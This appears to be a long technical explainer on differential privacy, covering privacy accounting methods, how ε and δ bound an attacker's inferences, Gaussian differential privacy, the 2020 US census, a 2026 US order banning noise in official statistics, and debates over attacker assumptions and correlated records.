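- Gaussian noise satisfies ρ-zCDP with ρ = Δ²/(2σ²).
- Any mechanism with pure ε-differential privacy satisfies zCDP with ρ = ε²/2.
- When several releases use the same data, their ρs add.
- A mechanism with ρ-zCDP satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy for every δ above 0, with ε = ρ + 2√(ρ·ln(1/δ)).

For the 100 Gaussian answers, each ρ is 1/(2 × 200) = 0.0025 and the total is 0.25. At δ = 10⁻⁶ the conversion gives ε = 0.25 + 2√(0.25 × 13.8) ≈ 4.0, compared with 6.3 from advanced composition for Laplace noise of the same size. The exact condition for Gaussian noise lowers the 4.0 to 3.3. Gaussian noise protects a single answer less well than Laplace noise does (ε = 0.27 at δ = 10⁻⁶, compared with 0.1 at δ = 0), but it gives the better combined guarantee for 100 answers.

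Rényi differential privacy, which Ilya Mironov proposed in 2017, is more flexible because it records a separate bound on the divergence for each order α instead of one number ρ. The curator adds up the bounds at each order across releases, then converts to ε and δ at whichever order gives the best result. This suits mechanisms whose bounds do not follow the straight line ρα, such as Gaussian noise added to calculations on random batches of data.

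### What numerical accountants compute

Concentrated and Rényi privacy replace the true distribution of the privacy loss with a bound on it. A numerical accountant is a program that calculates with the distribution itself to find the mechanism's privacy curve, which gives the smallest δ that holds at each ε.

Accountants rely on the fact that the privacy losses of separate releases add. If Z is the total loss, the smallest δ for a given ε is

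δ(ε) = E[max(0, 1 − e^(ε−Z))].

As in the definition, only probability in excess of the e^ε limit counts towards δ.

The hard part is finding the distribution of a sum of thousands of losses. *Computing Tight Differential Privacy Guarantees Using FFT* (2019) does this with the fast Fourier transform, which turns adding random quantities into multiplication. The method lists the probabilities of one release's loss at evenly spaced points. It transforms this list, raises each entry to the power k and transforms the result back, which gives the distribution for k releases. It then adds up the contributions to δ from all points above ε. Rounding losses to the evenly spaced points introduces a small error, but always rounding up makes ε slightly too high, so the stated guarantee remains true.

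Accountants give tighter bounds than the theorems because they use the details of each mechanism. Even the best bound of Kairouz and colleagues must allow for the worst mechanism that fits the stated ε and δ, while an accountant uses the actual noise distribution, such as a Gaussian with σ = 14.1. The exact composition of stated pairs is also hard to compute when ε and δ differ between releases. Murtagh and Vadhan proved in *The Complexity of Computing the Optimal Composition of Differential Privacy* (2015) that this problem is #P-complete, which means it is as hard as a class of counting problems with no known efficient algorithm, although the answer can be approximated efficiently.

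The difference matters most for neural-network training, which may release noisy results thousands of times. Gopi, Lee and Wutschitz (2021), in *Numerical Composition of Differential Privacy*, compared methods on one such training set-up. The Rényi method substantially overestimated ε. A shortcut that treats the total privacy loss as exactly normal substantially underestimated it, which is more dangerous because people get less protection than reported. Their own accountant gave upper and lower bounds on ε that nearly coincided. They note that lowering the computed ε from 2 to 1 can allow four times as many passes over the data within the same privacy budget.

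Calculating the required noise has also become faster. For a training scheme that assigns each record to randomly chosen steps, *Fast Privacy Loss Accounting for Random Allocation via Multiscale FFT* (2026) reports finding the noise needed for a (1, 10⁻⁶) guarantee in a few minutes on a laptop, where an earlier method took several hours.

Gomez, Kulynych and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gaussian DP for Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees in Machine Learning* that the results of these programs can now be treated as exact, apart from rounding in computer arithmetic. But the computed ε does not apply to software that draws its noise or batches differently from the mechanism described to the accountant.

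## What risks do ε and δ stand for, and how are their values chosen?

An ε of 1 lets one person's record change the probability of any output by a factor of up to 2.7. A patient deciding whether to trust the clinic wants to know what somebody could find out, and we can use Bayes' rule to work that out from this bound.

### What ε does to an attacker's odds

Suppose an insurer knows the records of every other patient at the clinic and wants to find out whether Novak's record is in the database too. The insurer starts with some prior odds, meaning the probability that the record is there divided by the probability that it is not. Let D be the database with the record and D′ the database without it. When the clinic publishes an output y, Bayes' rule gives

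posterior odds = prior odds × Pr[M(D) = y] / Pr[M(D′) = y].

Because the insurer knows everybody else's record, D and D′ are the only two possible databases, and they are neighbours. Under pure differential privacy, the ratio on the right lies between e^(−ε) and e^ε. The release can therefore multiply or divide the insurer's odds by at most e^ε, whatever they were beforehand. If the noise is continuous, the same argument holds with probability densities in place of probabilities.

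An insurer who already knows that Novak is a patient may want to know whether Novak's record mentions the sickle cell trait. The two possible databases then differ in the contents of one record, so the relevant ε is the one for the replace-one relation. If the clinic stated its ε under add-or-remove, the insurer's odds that the record mentions the trait could change by a factor of up to e^(2ε).

Some mechanisms often reach the limit. If Novak is a carrier and the clinic adds Laplace noise to the true count of 83, half of all runs publish a value of 83 or more, and each such value multiplies the odds that Novak's record is in the data by exactly e^ε.

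### Membership inference accuracy

Researchers often state the risk as the accuracy of a membership inference attack, which tries to tell whether a given record was in the dataset. In the standard test, a fair coin decides whether to include Novak's record. The mechanism runs, and the attacker answers "in" or "out" after seeing the output. The false-alarm rate α is the probability that the attacker answers "in" when the record was absent, and the miss rate β is the probability that the attacker answers "out" when it was present.

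The definition of differential privacy limits both errors at once. Applying it to the outputs that lead the attacker to answer "in", and then to those that lead to "out", gives

1 − β ≤ e^ε·α + δ and 1 − α ≤ e^ε·β + δ.

Adding the two inequalities and rearranging shows that α + β is at least 2(1 − δ)/(e^ε + 1). With a fair coin, the attacker's accuracy is 1 − (α + β)/2, so it can be at most

(e^ε + δ)/(e^ε + 1).

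The table gives both bounds for pure differential privacy. A δ of one in a million would not change the accuracy figures at the precision shown, but rare outputs could raise the odds and the belief above their limits. The accuracy formula assumes an even prior, so the last column uses the best strategy for an attacker whose prior is 1 in 10,000.

| ε | Largest factor on the odds, e^ε | Highest belief, starting from 50% | Highest accuracy, starting from 50% | Highest belief, starting from 1 in 10,000 | Highest accuracy, starting from 1 in 10,000 |
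|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.11 | 52.5% | 52.5% | 0.011% | 99.99% |
| 1 | 2.72 | 73.1% | 73.1% | 0.027% | 99.99% |
| 3 | 20.1 | 95.3% | 95.3% | 0.20% | 99.99% |
| 8 | 2,981 | 99.97% | 99.97% | 23.0% | 99.99% |

If an attacker starts out thinking a fact is equally likely to be true or false, the same limit applies to their confidence and their accuracy. At ε = 1, for example, an attacker who is never more than 73.1% sure cannot be right more than 73.1% of the time. At ε = 3, such a fact has little protection.

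Accuracy is a poor measure of harm when the fact an attacker wants to learn is rare. If the fact is true of 0.01% of people, an attacker who always answers "no" is right 99.99% of the time without reading the release. At ε = 8, reading the release can raise the attacker's belief that the fact is true of one person from 0.01% to at most 23%. "No" is still the best answer, so the attacker's accuracy does not improve, but a 23% chance might be enough for an insurer to refuse that person a policy.

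### What δ allows

If the attacker must never raise a false alarm, α is 0, so the inequality for "in" answers means that 1 − β is at most δ. δ therefore limits the chance that the release proves Novak's record was in the database. An attacker who accepts a few false alarms can catch more people, but ε limits how many more.

The limit applies to each person separately, so the risk that someone is exposed grows with the size of the dataset. A mechanism that publishes each record in full with probability δ, independently of the others, satisfies the definition with ε = 0. With a million people and δ = 10⁻⁶, it exposes one person per run on average, and the chance that it exposes at least one is 63%. At δ = 10⁻⁹ that chance is one in a thousand. This example, like the mechanism that publishes one random record, shows why δ must be far below 1/n.

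The accuracy bound barely reflects this danger. Increasing δ from 0 to 0.001 at ε = 1 raises an attacker's highest possible accuracy by less than 0.03 percentage points, but in a dataset of a million people it also permits a mechanism that exposes a thousand of them.

Curators choose δ by convention. Gomez and colleagues mention two common choices, which are to set δ to 1/n^c for some c above 1 or to make it as small as the failure probabilities that cryptographers accept. For a million people, c = 1.1 gives a δ of 2.5 × 10⁻⁷, which still leaves the record-by-record mechanism a 22% chance of exposing somebody, while c = 2 reduces that chance to one in a million.

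Adding Gaussian noise never reveals a record outright, so a curator who uses it can justify a larger δ than the worst case would suggest. Readers can check that justification only if the curator publishes the mechanism along with ε and δ.

### Trade-off curves and Gaussian differential privacy

An attacker can catch more members by accepting more false alarms. The trade-off curve of a mechanism gives the lowest miss rate β that any test can reach at each false-alarm rate α. A higher curve means better privacy. If the curve is the highest possible, β = 1 − α, the attacker does no better than guessing at random.

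For a mechanism about which only ε and δ are known, the two inequalities above give the curve directly:

f(α) = max{0, 1 − δ − e^ε·α, e^(−ε)(1 − δ − α)}.

The curve that limits an attacker's detection rate at each false alarm rate consists of straight lines. At ε = 1 with a negligible δ, an attacker who wrongly flags 10% of people outside the dataset can correctly identify at most 27% of those in it, and one who wrongly flags 1% can identify at most 2.7%.

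Jinshuo Dong, Aaron Roth and Weijie Su made the curve itself the guarantee. Their definition, f-differential privacy, requires that for every pair of neighbouring datasets the mechanism's trade-off curve lies on or above a stated curve f. The most useful choice of f comes from a simple test. Someone draws one number from a bell curve with standard deviation 1, centred either at 0 or at μ, and the attacker must say which. The best strategy is to answer "μ" whenever the number exceeds some threshold, which gives the curve

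f(α) = Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − α) − μ),

where Φ, as before, is the probability that a standard normal variable is at most a given value, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. A mechanism satisfies μ-Gaussian differential privacy if telling two neighbouring datasets apart is at least as hard as this test. The parameter μ works like ε, so larger values mean less privacy.

For the Gaussian mechanism, μ is the sensitivity divided by the standard deviation of the noise. A count with noise of standard deviation 5 has μ = 0.2. When several releases use the same data, the combined μ is the square root of the sum of the squared μs. The clinic's 100 counts with noise of standard deviation 14.1 each have μ = 0.071, so their combined μ is 0.71. An attacker who accepts a 10% false-alarm rate then catches at most 28% of members, compared with 10% by random guessing.

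### How one pair can mislead

At δ = 10⁻⁶, the same 100 counts have an ε of 3.3. Someone who knows only these two numbers has to use the straight-line formula, under which an attacker with a 10% false-alarm rate could catch up to 97% of members. The correct limit is still 28%, because the mechanism has not changed.

Gomez and colleagues found a larger gap between the exact curve and a single (ε, δ) pair in neural-network training. They examined DP-SGD, a training algorithm that limits each example's influence and adds Gaussian noise at every step, with settings that earlier researchers used for large-scale image classification. Training runs for 2,000 steps, each using a random third of the data. At a false-alarm rate of 10%, an attacker can catch at most 61% of members under the exact curve. The single pair at δ = 10⁻⁵ gives a limit of 99.95%, which is almost no guarantee.

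The pair with δ = 10⁻⁵ is correct, but it describes a part of the curve that hardly matters at 10% false alarms. Each pair gives a straight line that touches the true curve at one point, along with that line's mirror image. For this training run, the line for δ = 10⁻⁵ touches the curve where the false-alarm rate is below one in 10 million. A Gaussian curve with μ = 1.56 reproduces the 61% limit, and a mechanism with that curve also satisfies differential privacy with ε = 0.78 and δ = 0.39. At 10% false alarms, this second pair gives the correct limit, e^0.78 × 0.1 + 0.39 ≈ 0.61. No one would publish it, though, because a δ of 0.39 suggests a mechanism that exposes people two times out of five.

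Comparing guarantees by ε alone can mislead when their δs differ. Gomez and colleagues point out that a mechanism with ε = 8 at δ = 10⁻⁹ can be more private in every respect than one with ε = 6 at δ = 10⁻⁵. If both use plain Gaussian noise, the exact condition gives a μ of about 1.26 for the first and 1.31 for the second, and a lower μ means more privacy. Papers usually set δ according to the size of the dataset, so the εs they report for different datasets often can't be compared.

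They propose that researchers report μ instead. A numerical accountant computes the exact trade-off curve, and a short search finds the smallest μ whose Gaussian curve lies on or below it everywhere. They measure the fit by how far the exact curve would have to move down and to the left to lie below the reported one. For the training run, this distance is 0.1 percentage points with μ and 21.7 with the single (ε, δ) pair. Unlike the shortcut that treats the total privacy loss as exactly normal, this method may overstate the privacy loss but never understates it.

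The proposal does not suit every mechanism. Pure differential privacy fits a single release with Laplace noise slightly better than the Gaussian curve does (3.4 points against 3.7). No finite μ covers a mechanism that publishes somebody's record once in a million runs, because a published record allows a catch with no false alarms, and the Gaussian curve allows no catches at a false-alarm rate of 0.

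### The 2020 census

The US Census Bureau protected the results of the 2020 census with differentially private noise. Kulynych and colleagues report that the release of all state-level data satisfies ε = 10.6 at δ = 10⁻¹⁰, and they compare three ways of calculating the resulting risk. Each gives the most that the release could raise an attacker's success at guessing something about a person. The standard calculation from ε and δ gives more than 99 percentage points. A numerical method based on Rényi differential privacy gives 73 points, and their own method, based on the trade-off curve, gives 52.

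These numbers are consistent if the mechanism satisfies zero-concentrated differential privacy with ρ = 1. The conversion rule then gives ε = 1 + 2√(ln 10¹⁰) = 10.6. Gaussian noise with ρ = 1 has μ = √2, or about 1.41, and Gomez and colleagues also found that a Gaussian curve fits the Census Bureau's algorithm very closely. The largest gap that the curve for μ = √2 permits is 2Φ(μ/2) − 1, or 52 points. It occurs for an attacker who would be right 24% of the time without the release and could be right up to 76% of the time with it. This gain is substantial, but it assumes the attacker knows everyone else's census record.

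Kulynych and colleagues add a more reassuring figure. For an attacker trying to infer a disease that affects one person in 10,000, they put the gain at less than 0.001 points. (The example is hypothetical, since the census does not ask about diseases.) The Gaussian curve does not support this number. Their bound on the success rate is 1 − f(baseline), where the baseline is the success rate without the release. For a baseline of 1 in 10,000 it gives

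1 − Φ(Φ⁻¹(0.9999) − 1.41) ≈ 1.06%,

which is a gain of about 1.05 points and roughly a hundredfold increase. This baseline suits a secret with 10,000 equally likely values, such as a four-digit code, better than it suits a disease. Someone guessing about a disease can say "healthy" and be right 99.99% of the time, and under the paper's own definition that is the baseline. The gain is then at most 0.01 points, simply because there is no room for more. Neither reading gives a figure below 0.001.

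For a rare disease, the attacker's error rates describe the privacy risk better. With μ = 1.41, an attacker who wrongly flags 1% of healthy people can correctly flag at most 18% of those who have the disease. Because the disease is so rare, only about one in 550 flagged people would have it.

### Rules of thumb

Mathematics can show what an ε permits, but not how much risk is acceptable. Pathiraja and Reiter (2026), in *Setting the Privacy Budget in Differential Privacy by Bounding Adversaries' Odds*, note that researchers recommend an ε below 1 but practitioners use larger values. Kulynych and colleagues report that a common rule in deep learning is to keep ε below 10. An ε of 10 allows an attacker's odds to change by a factor of about 22,000, so the definition alone cannot justify that rule. Justifying it requires the mechanism's actual trade-off curve, or experiments in which mechanisms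 with an ε above 10 prevented practical reconstruction attacks.

The values are large partly because curators often start with the accuracy they need. Suppose the clinic wants to publish 20 counts, each within about 15 of the truth. Laplace noise keeps 95% of answers within about 3/ε of the truth, so each count needs ε = 0.2, and basic composition gives a total of 4. The clinic can then accept that an attacker's odds may change by a factor of up to 55, publish fewer counts, or tolerate larger errors. If it had a thousand times as many patients and could accept errors a thousand times as large, it could publish the same table with a total ε of 0.004.

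### Starting from the risk instead

Pathiraja and Reiter work in the opposite direction, from tolerable odds to ε. They divide the attacker's odds that a person has a sensitive trait if that person is in the data by the odds if the person is not. The curator decides how much the release may increase this ratio, and the limit can depend on the attacker's prior beliefs. In their example, the ratio may at most double for attackers who start with a ratio of 1, meaning that participation by itself tells them nothing. The example allows larger increases for attackers who start with a very low ratio, because their suspicions remain weak, and for those who start with a high one, because they were already convinced. The curator converts each limit into an ε and uses the smallest.

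In this illustration, the doubling limit is the strictest. If the clinic publishes only a noisy count of carriers, a person's trait changes the count by 1, so the release can multiply the ratio by at most e^ε. Keeping this factor to at most 2 requires an ε of at most ln 2, or about 0.69, the same as in Warner's survey when respondents tell the truth two times out of three. For an arbitrary release with ε stated under add-or-remove, the factor could be e^(2ε), which lowers the limit on ε to about 0.35.

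The method separates what the published results reveal about a person from what the person's participation alone reveals. A case-control study, as in their example, might recruit equal numbers of people with and without a disease that affects one person in 10,000. Anyone who learns that Novak took part can raise the odds that Novak has the disease from 1:9,999 to even before seeing any results, and adding noise to the results cannot prevent that. The method also assumes that the attacker's beliefs about the other participants do not depend on whether Novak is among them. Pathiraja and Reiter warn that this assumption may fail in a small dataset or one whose records depend on each other.

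Kulynych and colleagues also start from the risk. The curator sets a maximum success rate for an attack, and a program uses the trade-off curve to find the least noise that keeps attacks within that limit. This takes about 20% less noise than earlier conversions for the same risk. When they trained the language model GPT-2 to classify texts by sentiment, the change raised accuracy from 52% to 70%. Protection was no weaker by this measure, because the older methods had added noise to guard against attacks that were not possible.

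### Guidance on reporting

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's 2025 *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* arranges what evaluators should check as a pyramid, with ε and the unit of privacy near the top and factors such as security and data collection at the base. The upper layers depend on the lower ones, so a small ε gives little protection if the raw records are easy to steal.

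Dibia and colleagues found that deployments often do not fully disclose their guarantees. They interviewed twelve experts about what organisations should publish and used the answers to design a privacy label, a short standard summary that would accompany a release. Such a label would help most by stating what ε alone omits, such as whether the guarantee covers one taxi trip or a passenger's whole history.

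Gomez and colleagues want a more informative number, and the experts' label would put that number in context. The two ideas are compatible, since a label could state the unit of privacy, the neighbouring relation and μ, and refer specialists to the full curve.

### The US order against noise in official statistics

On 4 June 2026 an administrative order, the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026), banned "noise infusion" from everything the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis publish. The agencies must instead prefer coarsening, which means publishing less detail, such as rounded figures or ages grouped into ranges. As a last resort they may withhold figures (suppression). According to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026), the ban also covers two older techniques, swapping attributes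 between records and publishing synthetic data.

The order rules out differential privacy for these agencies' publications. Ordinary coarsening and suppression are deterministic, and no deterministic mechanism whose output depends on the data can satisfy the definition. If the clinic rounds its counts to the nearest 10, it publishes 80 for 84 carriers and 90 for 85. An insurer who knows that 84 of the other patients are carriers learns from a published 90 that Novak is one too. Coarser figures make such cases less common but do not limit what an attacker can learn when one occurs.

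The order names accuracy as the department's primary objective but, as the North Carolina Office of State Budget and Management (2026) points out, gives no reason for the change in policy. Officials later argued in public remarks that noise erodes trust in official statistics because the advanced techniques are hard to explain. The Census Bureau's account of the policy, last revised in August, cites concerns that noise made the figures less accurate and less trustworthy.

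Differential privacy made the 2020 census figures less accurate than those of 2010. Desfontaines accepts this in *Banning noise will be a disaster for statistical data products* but disputes the comparison. The Census Bureau had relied mainly on swapping from 1990 to 2010, then discovered that outsiders could use the published tables to reconstruct individual records, which federal law requires it to keep confidential. It tried several replacements and, by this account, chose differential privacy because it preserved the most useful detail among the methods that stopped the attack. The 2020 noise should therefore be compared with other methods that also stop the attack. Desfontaines expects the methods that a noise ban would still allow to make statistics much less useful, much less safe, or both.

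Dwork (2026) makes a similar argument in *An American privacy emergency*, a post that other leading researchers co-signed. The post describes the permitted methods as techniques from the early 1970s and warns that the order will lead to less useful statistics, weaker protection or both. The Association of Public Data Users (APDU, 2026) adds that modern computing and AI have made it easier to identify people from published data.

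The Bureau itself supports the critics' warning about lost data, acknowledging that coarsening and suppression can reduce the detail available for small areas and small population groups. Talking Points Memo's *Census Bureau Officials Field Questions About Politicization and Data Loss* (2026) reports that officials conceded at a meeting of statisticians in Boston that the rule will make it impossible to publish some data. Hart's *Accuracy, Access, and Confidentiality* (2026) reports that the Bureau's leaders said at the same meeting that they were not discontinuing any data products. Both statements can be true, since the Bureau can keep publishing a table with fewer rows.

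The Bureau of Economic Analysis, which mainly protects information supplied by companies, gives a more favourable account. It was about to start adding noise when the order came, and switched to aggregation and rounding instead. It reports that the updated method lets it publish more data while still protecting what companies disclose. The census is a harder case because it covers everyone in far greater detail.

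Legal challenges to the census noise predate the order. According to Michigan Public's *A Trump push to cut 'statistical noise' could mean less data* (2026), Republican officials in Alabama sued unsuccessfully to block the noise, and states drew their voting districts from the noisy data. In 2025 America First Legal, a group that Stephen Miller co-founded, sued to force new 2020 results. Three judges ruled that it had missed the deadline. The group filed again, and its case now challenges another of the Bureau's statistical techniques. The state population totals never contained noise.

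The order remains in force but applies only to new products, so the 2020 census results stay as they are. Outside researchers who work with the Bureau's confidential data may still use noise in their own reports if they add a disclaimer. The main disruption so far has been to the American Community Survey, the Bureau's main source of local statistics such as income, housing and health insurance. In August the U.S. Census Bureau (2026) announced that it was determining the release date for the survey's 2025 one-year estimates while it looked for methods that comply. The Census Project (2026), a coalition of more than 800 organisations, told the Commerce Department in September that the order had directly caused the delay.

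The Bureau later set 29 October as the release date. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Census Bureau Statement on 2021-2025 American Community Survey 5-Year Estimates* (2026) gave January 2027 as the target for the five-year estimates. The Bureau expects the survey to comply fully with the order by 2029. It plans to publish a trial dataset in mid-2027 so that the public can comment on its methods before the 2030 census.

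## What does the guarantee assume about an attacker?

Rounding a count to the nearest 10 hides Novak's record from most insurers, but not from one that knows that exactly 84 of the other patients are carriers. Every protection that relies on an attacker's ignorance has this weakness. Differential privacy assumes very little about the attacker. Its guarantee holds even against someone who has unlimited computing power, knows how the mechanism works, knows every record in the database except one, and learns more at any time after the release.

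### Why the attacker does not appear in the proof

The definition compares a mechanism's output probabilities on two neighbouring datasets, and neither side of the inequality mentions an attacker. To bring one in, let z stand for everything an insurer knows from other sources, and let g be the rule by which the insurer turns z and the clinic's release into a decision about Novak. For a fixed z, applying g is post-processing, so

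Pr[g(M(D), z) = "refuse"] ≤ e^ε · Pr[g(M(D′), z) = "refuse"] + δ.

The rule g can be any function, including one that no computer could finish evaluating. The proof uses only the set of releases that lead to a refusal, which exists whether or not anyone can compute it. The guarantee therefore holds even against the attacker in Dinur and Nissim's first reconstruction attack, who checks all 2ⁿ possible databases. Most encryption is weaker in this respect, because it protects a message only until somebody finds a fast way to solve certain mathematical problems.

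The auxiliary information z can be a voter list, office gossip or the full records of all the other patients. The inequality holds whatever z contains, because z is the same on both sides. The rule g can also include waiting ten years and looking up whatever has appeared by then. If another release from the same records appears during that time, composition gives the guarantee for the two releases together.

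The attacker may also know the mechanism, including ε and the exact distribution of the noise, because the probabilities in the definition already describe that mechanism. Curators can therefore publish their methods, which helps honest analysts allow for the noise, but they must keep the random draws secret. If the clinic publishes 85.3 and the insurer learns that the noise was 2.3, the insurer can subtract it and get 83. The guarantee also assumes that the curator keeps the raw records safe and that the software works as described.

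k-anonymity shows what happens when a method does depend on what the attacker knows. In an example from Ganta, Kasiviswanathan and Smith (2008), in *Composition Attacks and Auxiliary Information in Data Privacy*, two hospitals in the same city each publish a table of anonymised patient records. Alice's employer knows that she is 28, lives in ZIP code 13012 and visited both. Four records in the first table could be hers, and they list AIDS, heart disease and two viral infections. Six records in the second table could be hers, and they list AIDS, flu, two cases of tuberculosis and two of cancer. Only AIDS appears in both lists, so the employer learns her diagnosis, although each hospital followed its own rule correctly. The same attack worked on two census databases that Ganta and colleagues protected with k-anonymity and two of its refinements. Differential privacy would have limited the damage,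 because composition also covers releases by hospitals that never consult each other.

### Why no useful release can teach nothing about anyone

A stronger promise against such an attacker would be Dalenius's goal that nobody should learn anything about a person from a database that they could not learn without it. According to Tschantz, Sen and Datta (2019), in *Differential Privacy as a Causal Property*, Dalenius counted any such gain in knowledge as a disclosure in his 1977 paper, but considered it infeasible to eliminate disclosures entirely.

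In Dwork's example, someone who knows how much taller or shorter a man is than the average Lithuanian woman can work out his height from a table that gives that average. Dwork and Naor (2010), in *On the Difficulties of Disclosure Prevention in Statistical Databases*, prove that for any useful release there is auxiliary information that is harmless by itself but exposes a secret when combined with the release.

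Suppose somebody who has seen the clinic's records tells an insurer that Novak is a carrier if and only if most of the patients are women. If the insurer thinks there is an even chance that most are women, it learns nothing about Novak from the hint alone. When the clinic then publishes that about 560 of its 1,000 patients are women, the insurer learns that Novak is a carrier, even if noise has shifted the count by a few patients.

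The general proof follows the same plan. Readers of a useful release must learn answers to some questions that they could not have answered beforehand. A randomness extractor, a standard tool, turns those answers into a string of bits r that looks random to anyone who has not seen the release. The hint is the secret written in bits, with each bit flipped where r has a 1. The hint also looks random without r, but anyone who reads the release can compute r and undo the flips.

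Because the answers are noisy, the person who prepares the hint cannot know exactly which ones the attacker will see. Dwork and Naor solve this with a fuzzy extractor, which recovers the same r from any set of answers close enough to the true ones. The attacker then succeeds with probability close to 1, while someone who has the hint but not the answers does little better than someone with only general knowledge.

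Dwork and Naor accept that their hint is arguably contrived. Their theorem shows that no useful mechanism can rule out an attacker with such information, not that attackers usually have it. Assuming that the attacker has limited computing power doesn't avoid the problem, because preparing and using the hint takes little computation whenever a secret is easy to find in the raw data.

The result is surprising at first because encryption can meet a very similar goal. Dwork attributes the difference to who reads the message. An encrypted message is useful only to the recipient, who has a key that the eavesdropper lacks, but a published statistic has to be useful to every reader, including the attacker. The information in the release can therefore serve as a secret key between the attacker and whoever prepared the hint.

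The attack also works on people who are not in the database, such as the man in the height example, so staying out does not protect them. Differential privacy therefore makes only a relative promise, that any harm from a release would be almost as likely without the person's data.

### The smoking study

Kasiviswanathan and Smith illustrate the relative promise with a clinical study of smoking and lung disease. A health insurer that did not know of the link reads the results and raises its premiums for smokers. Alice smokes, so she pays more. The insurer's new belief about her health comes from the study's findings and not from her record, so her premium would have risen in the same way if she had refused to take part.

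A definition that prevented this would also make the study useless. Any bound on how much an attacker's beliefs can change from before a release to after it must therefore exclude some attackers. The 2006 paper by Dwork and colleagues gave such a bound for attackers who know every record but one. The beliefs of an attacker like the insurer, who knows few records and has much to learn about the population, can change much more.

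Kasiviswanathan and Smith instead compare two beliefs that the attacker could hold after the release. Let b(x) be the probability that the attacker assigns beforehand to each possible database x. The attacker can hold any beliefs, including that some people's records resemble each other. After seeing an output y, Bayes' rule gives

B(x | y) = Pr[M(x) = y] · b(x) / Σ Pr[M(x′) = y] · b(x′),

where the sum runs over every possible database x′. Now imagine that the curator had replaced Alice's record with a fixed default value before running the mechanism. Each database x would have become x₋, which differs from x in at most her record, and the attacker's belief would have been

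B₋(x | y) = Pr[M(x₋) = y] · b(x) / Σ Pr[M(x′₋) = y] · b(x′).

Differential privacy keeps these two beliefs close. Since x and x₋ are neighbours (or identical), Pr[M(x) = y] is within a factor of e^ε of Pr[M(x₋) = y]. The same is true of every term in the sum, and so of the whole sum. Dividing one by the other gives

e^(−2ε) · B₋(x | y) ≤ B(x | y) ≤ e^(2ε) · B₋(x | y).

The exponent is 2ε because Alice's record can make the output more likely under some databases and less likely under others. The proof uses no property of b, so the result holds for any prior beliefs.

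The same argument limits how much Alice's record can change the odds of any statement about the world. Suppose a study with ε = 0.1 leaves the insurer 95% sure that smoking causes lung disease. Had the same results come from data without Alice's record, the insurer would have been between 94% and 96% sure. The theorem does not limit how much the study as a whole changes the insurer's belief, which may have started at 10%.

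Kasiviswanathan and Smith express the result as a limit on how much the probability of any event can differ between the two beliefs. Their proof gives a limit of e^(2ε) − 1. (The theorem as first stated has e^ε − 1, but the proof assumes a mechanism that satisfies ε/2-differential privacy.) At ε = 0.1 the limit is 22 percentage points, and above about ε = 0.35 it exceeds 100 points, so it no longer rules anything out. The bound on the odds is tighter, limiting the difference to 5 points at ε = 0.1 and 46 points at ε = 1.

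The version for (ε, δ) is weaker. In a database of n people, the difference stays below e^(3ε) − 1 + 2√(nδ) for everyone at once, except with probability at most 4√(nδ). For the clinic's 1,000 patients at ε = 0.1 and δ = 10⁻⁶, the limit is about 41 percentage points and may fail up to 13% of the time. The theorem probably overstates the danger, since its proof must cover the worst mechanism and the worst beliefs, but it is another reason to keep δ far below 1/n. Kasiviswanathan and Smith recommend a δ smaller than about ε²/n.

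### Do the records have to be independent?

Many researchers have argued that differential privacy implicitly assumes that records are independent. In 2011 Daniel Kifer and Ashwin Machanavajjhala disputed the popular claim that the definition assumes nothing about how the data was generated. They argued that a privacy definition should hide the evidence that a person took part, and that a single record contains all of this evidence only if the records are independent. Several later papers state the independence assumption without qualification.

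An example from Tschantz, Sen and Datta, adapted from Kifer and Machanavajjhala, shows the problem. Ada and her son Byron are thinking of joining a survey about a genetic disease. Their health is related, so Byron's record reveals something about Ada. She wonders whether this weakens the guarantee for her.

Suppose an insurer who knows nobody's record wants to find out what Ada's record says. The probability of an output y, given that her record is a, is an average over everybody else's records r:

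Pr[y | Ada's record is a] = Σ Pr[r | Ada's record is a] · Pr[M(a, r) = y].

Differential privacy limits how much the second factor can change when a changes. If the records are independent, the first factor does not change, so the sum changes by at most a factor of e^ε. If Byron's record is among the others, the first factor changes too, and the e^ε limit on the sum no longer follows.

In the extreme case, Byron has the disease exactly when Ada does. The survey's count then differs by 2 instead of 1 depending on whether Ada is ill. With Laplace noise at ε = 1, the release can change the insurer's odds about Ada by a factor of up to 7.4, compared with at most 2.7 for an unrelated participant. If ten relatives, including Ada, either all had the disease or all didn't, the factor could reach about 22,000, which the bound for groups already allows.

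Cuff and Yu wrote in 2016 that the definition implicitly assumes an attacker who already knows all records but one. Researchers often call this the "strong" attacker, but protection against such an attacker does not imply protection against those who know less. In the example above, an insurer who knows Byron's record already knows Ada's status and learns nothing from the survey, while an insurer who knows neither can learn a lot. Tschantz and colleagues point out that the better-informed attacker may learn more or less than the other, depending on whether the release adds to what that attacker knows or repeats it.

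Tschantz and colleagues resolve the dispute by separating a person's status from the person's record. Ada's status is a fact about her body. Her record is what the survey receives. Imagine a scientist who could change one of them and leave everything else to follow:

- Changing only Ada's record affects the output in one way, through that record. The output's probabilities change by a factor of at most e^ε.
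- Changing Ada's genes before Byron's birth affects the output through her record and through his, so the factor can reach e^(2ε).
- Changing Byron's genes affects only his record, because a son's genes do not cause his mother's. The factor is at most e^ε again.

The definition concerns the first change, setting a record's value. Tschantz and colleagues prove that a mechanism satisfies ε-differential privacy exactly when, for every population, setting one record to one value rather than another changes the probability of any output by a factor of at most e^ε. This doesn't require the records to be independent, because setting one record reveals nothing about the others. Observing a record reveals something about related records, which is why the insurer's sum behaves differently.

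So differential privacy limits what Ada's record causes, and limits what an attacker can infer about her only under further assumptions. Everyone in the dispute accepts the mathematics, but they disagree about which limit should be called privacy. Tschantz and colleagues report that Frank McSherry, one of the definition's inventors, distinguishes between secrets that a person hands over and secrets about a person that others may work out. McSherry argues that banning all inferences of the second kind would stop people from using data and prevent scientific progress. In 2012 Kifer and Machanavajjhala argued that useful definitions need assumptions about the data, and proposed Pufferfish, a framework in which the curator states those assumptions openly. Given Dwork and Naor's theorem, anyone who wants to limit inference has to make some such assumption.

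The causal reading is the useful one for Ada's own decision, but staying out removes only the risk that comes from her own record. If Byron takes part, his record alone can still change the insurer's odds about her by a factor of e^ε. Tschantz and colleagues make the same point about a neural network that predicts sexual orientation from photographs of faces. Even if its developers trained it with differential privacy, anyone could run it on a photograph of someone who never took part. A person worried about this would have to persuade other people not to contribute.

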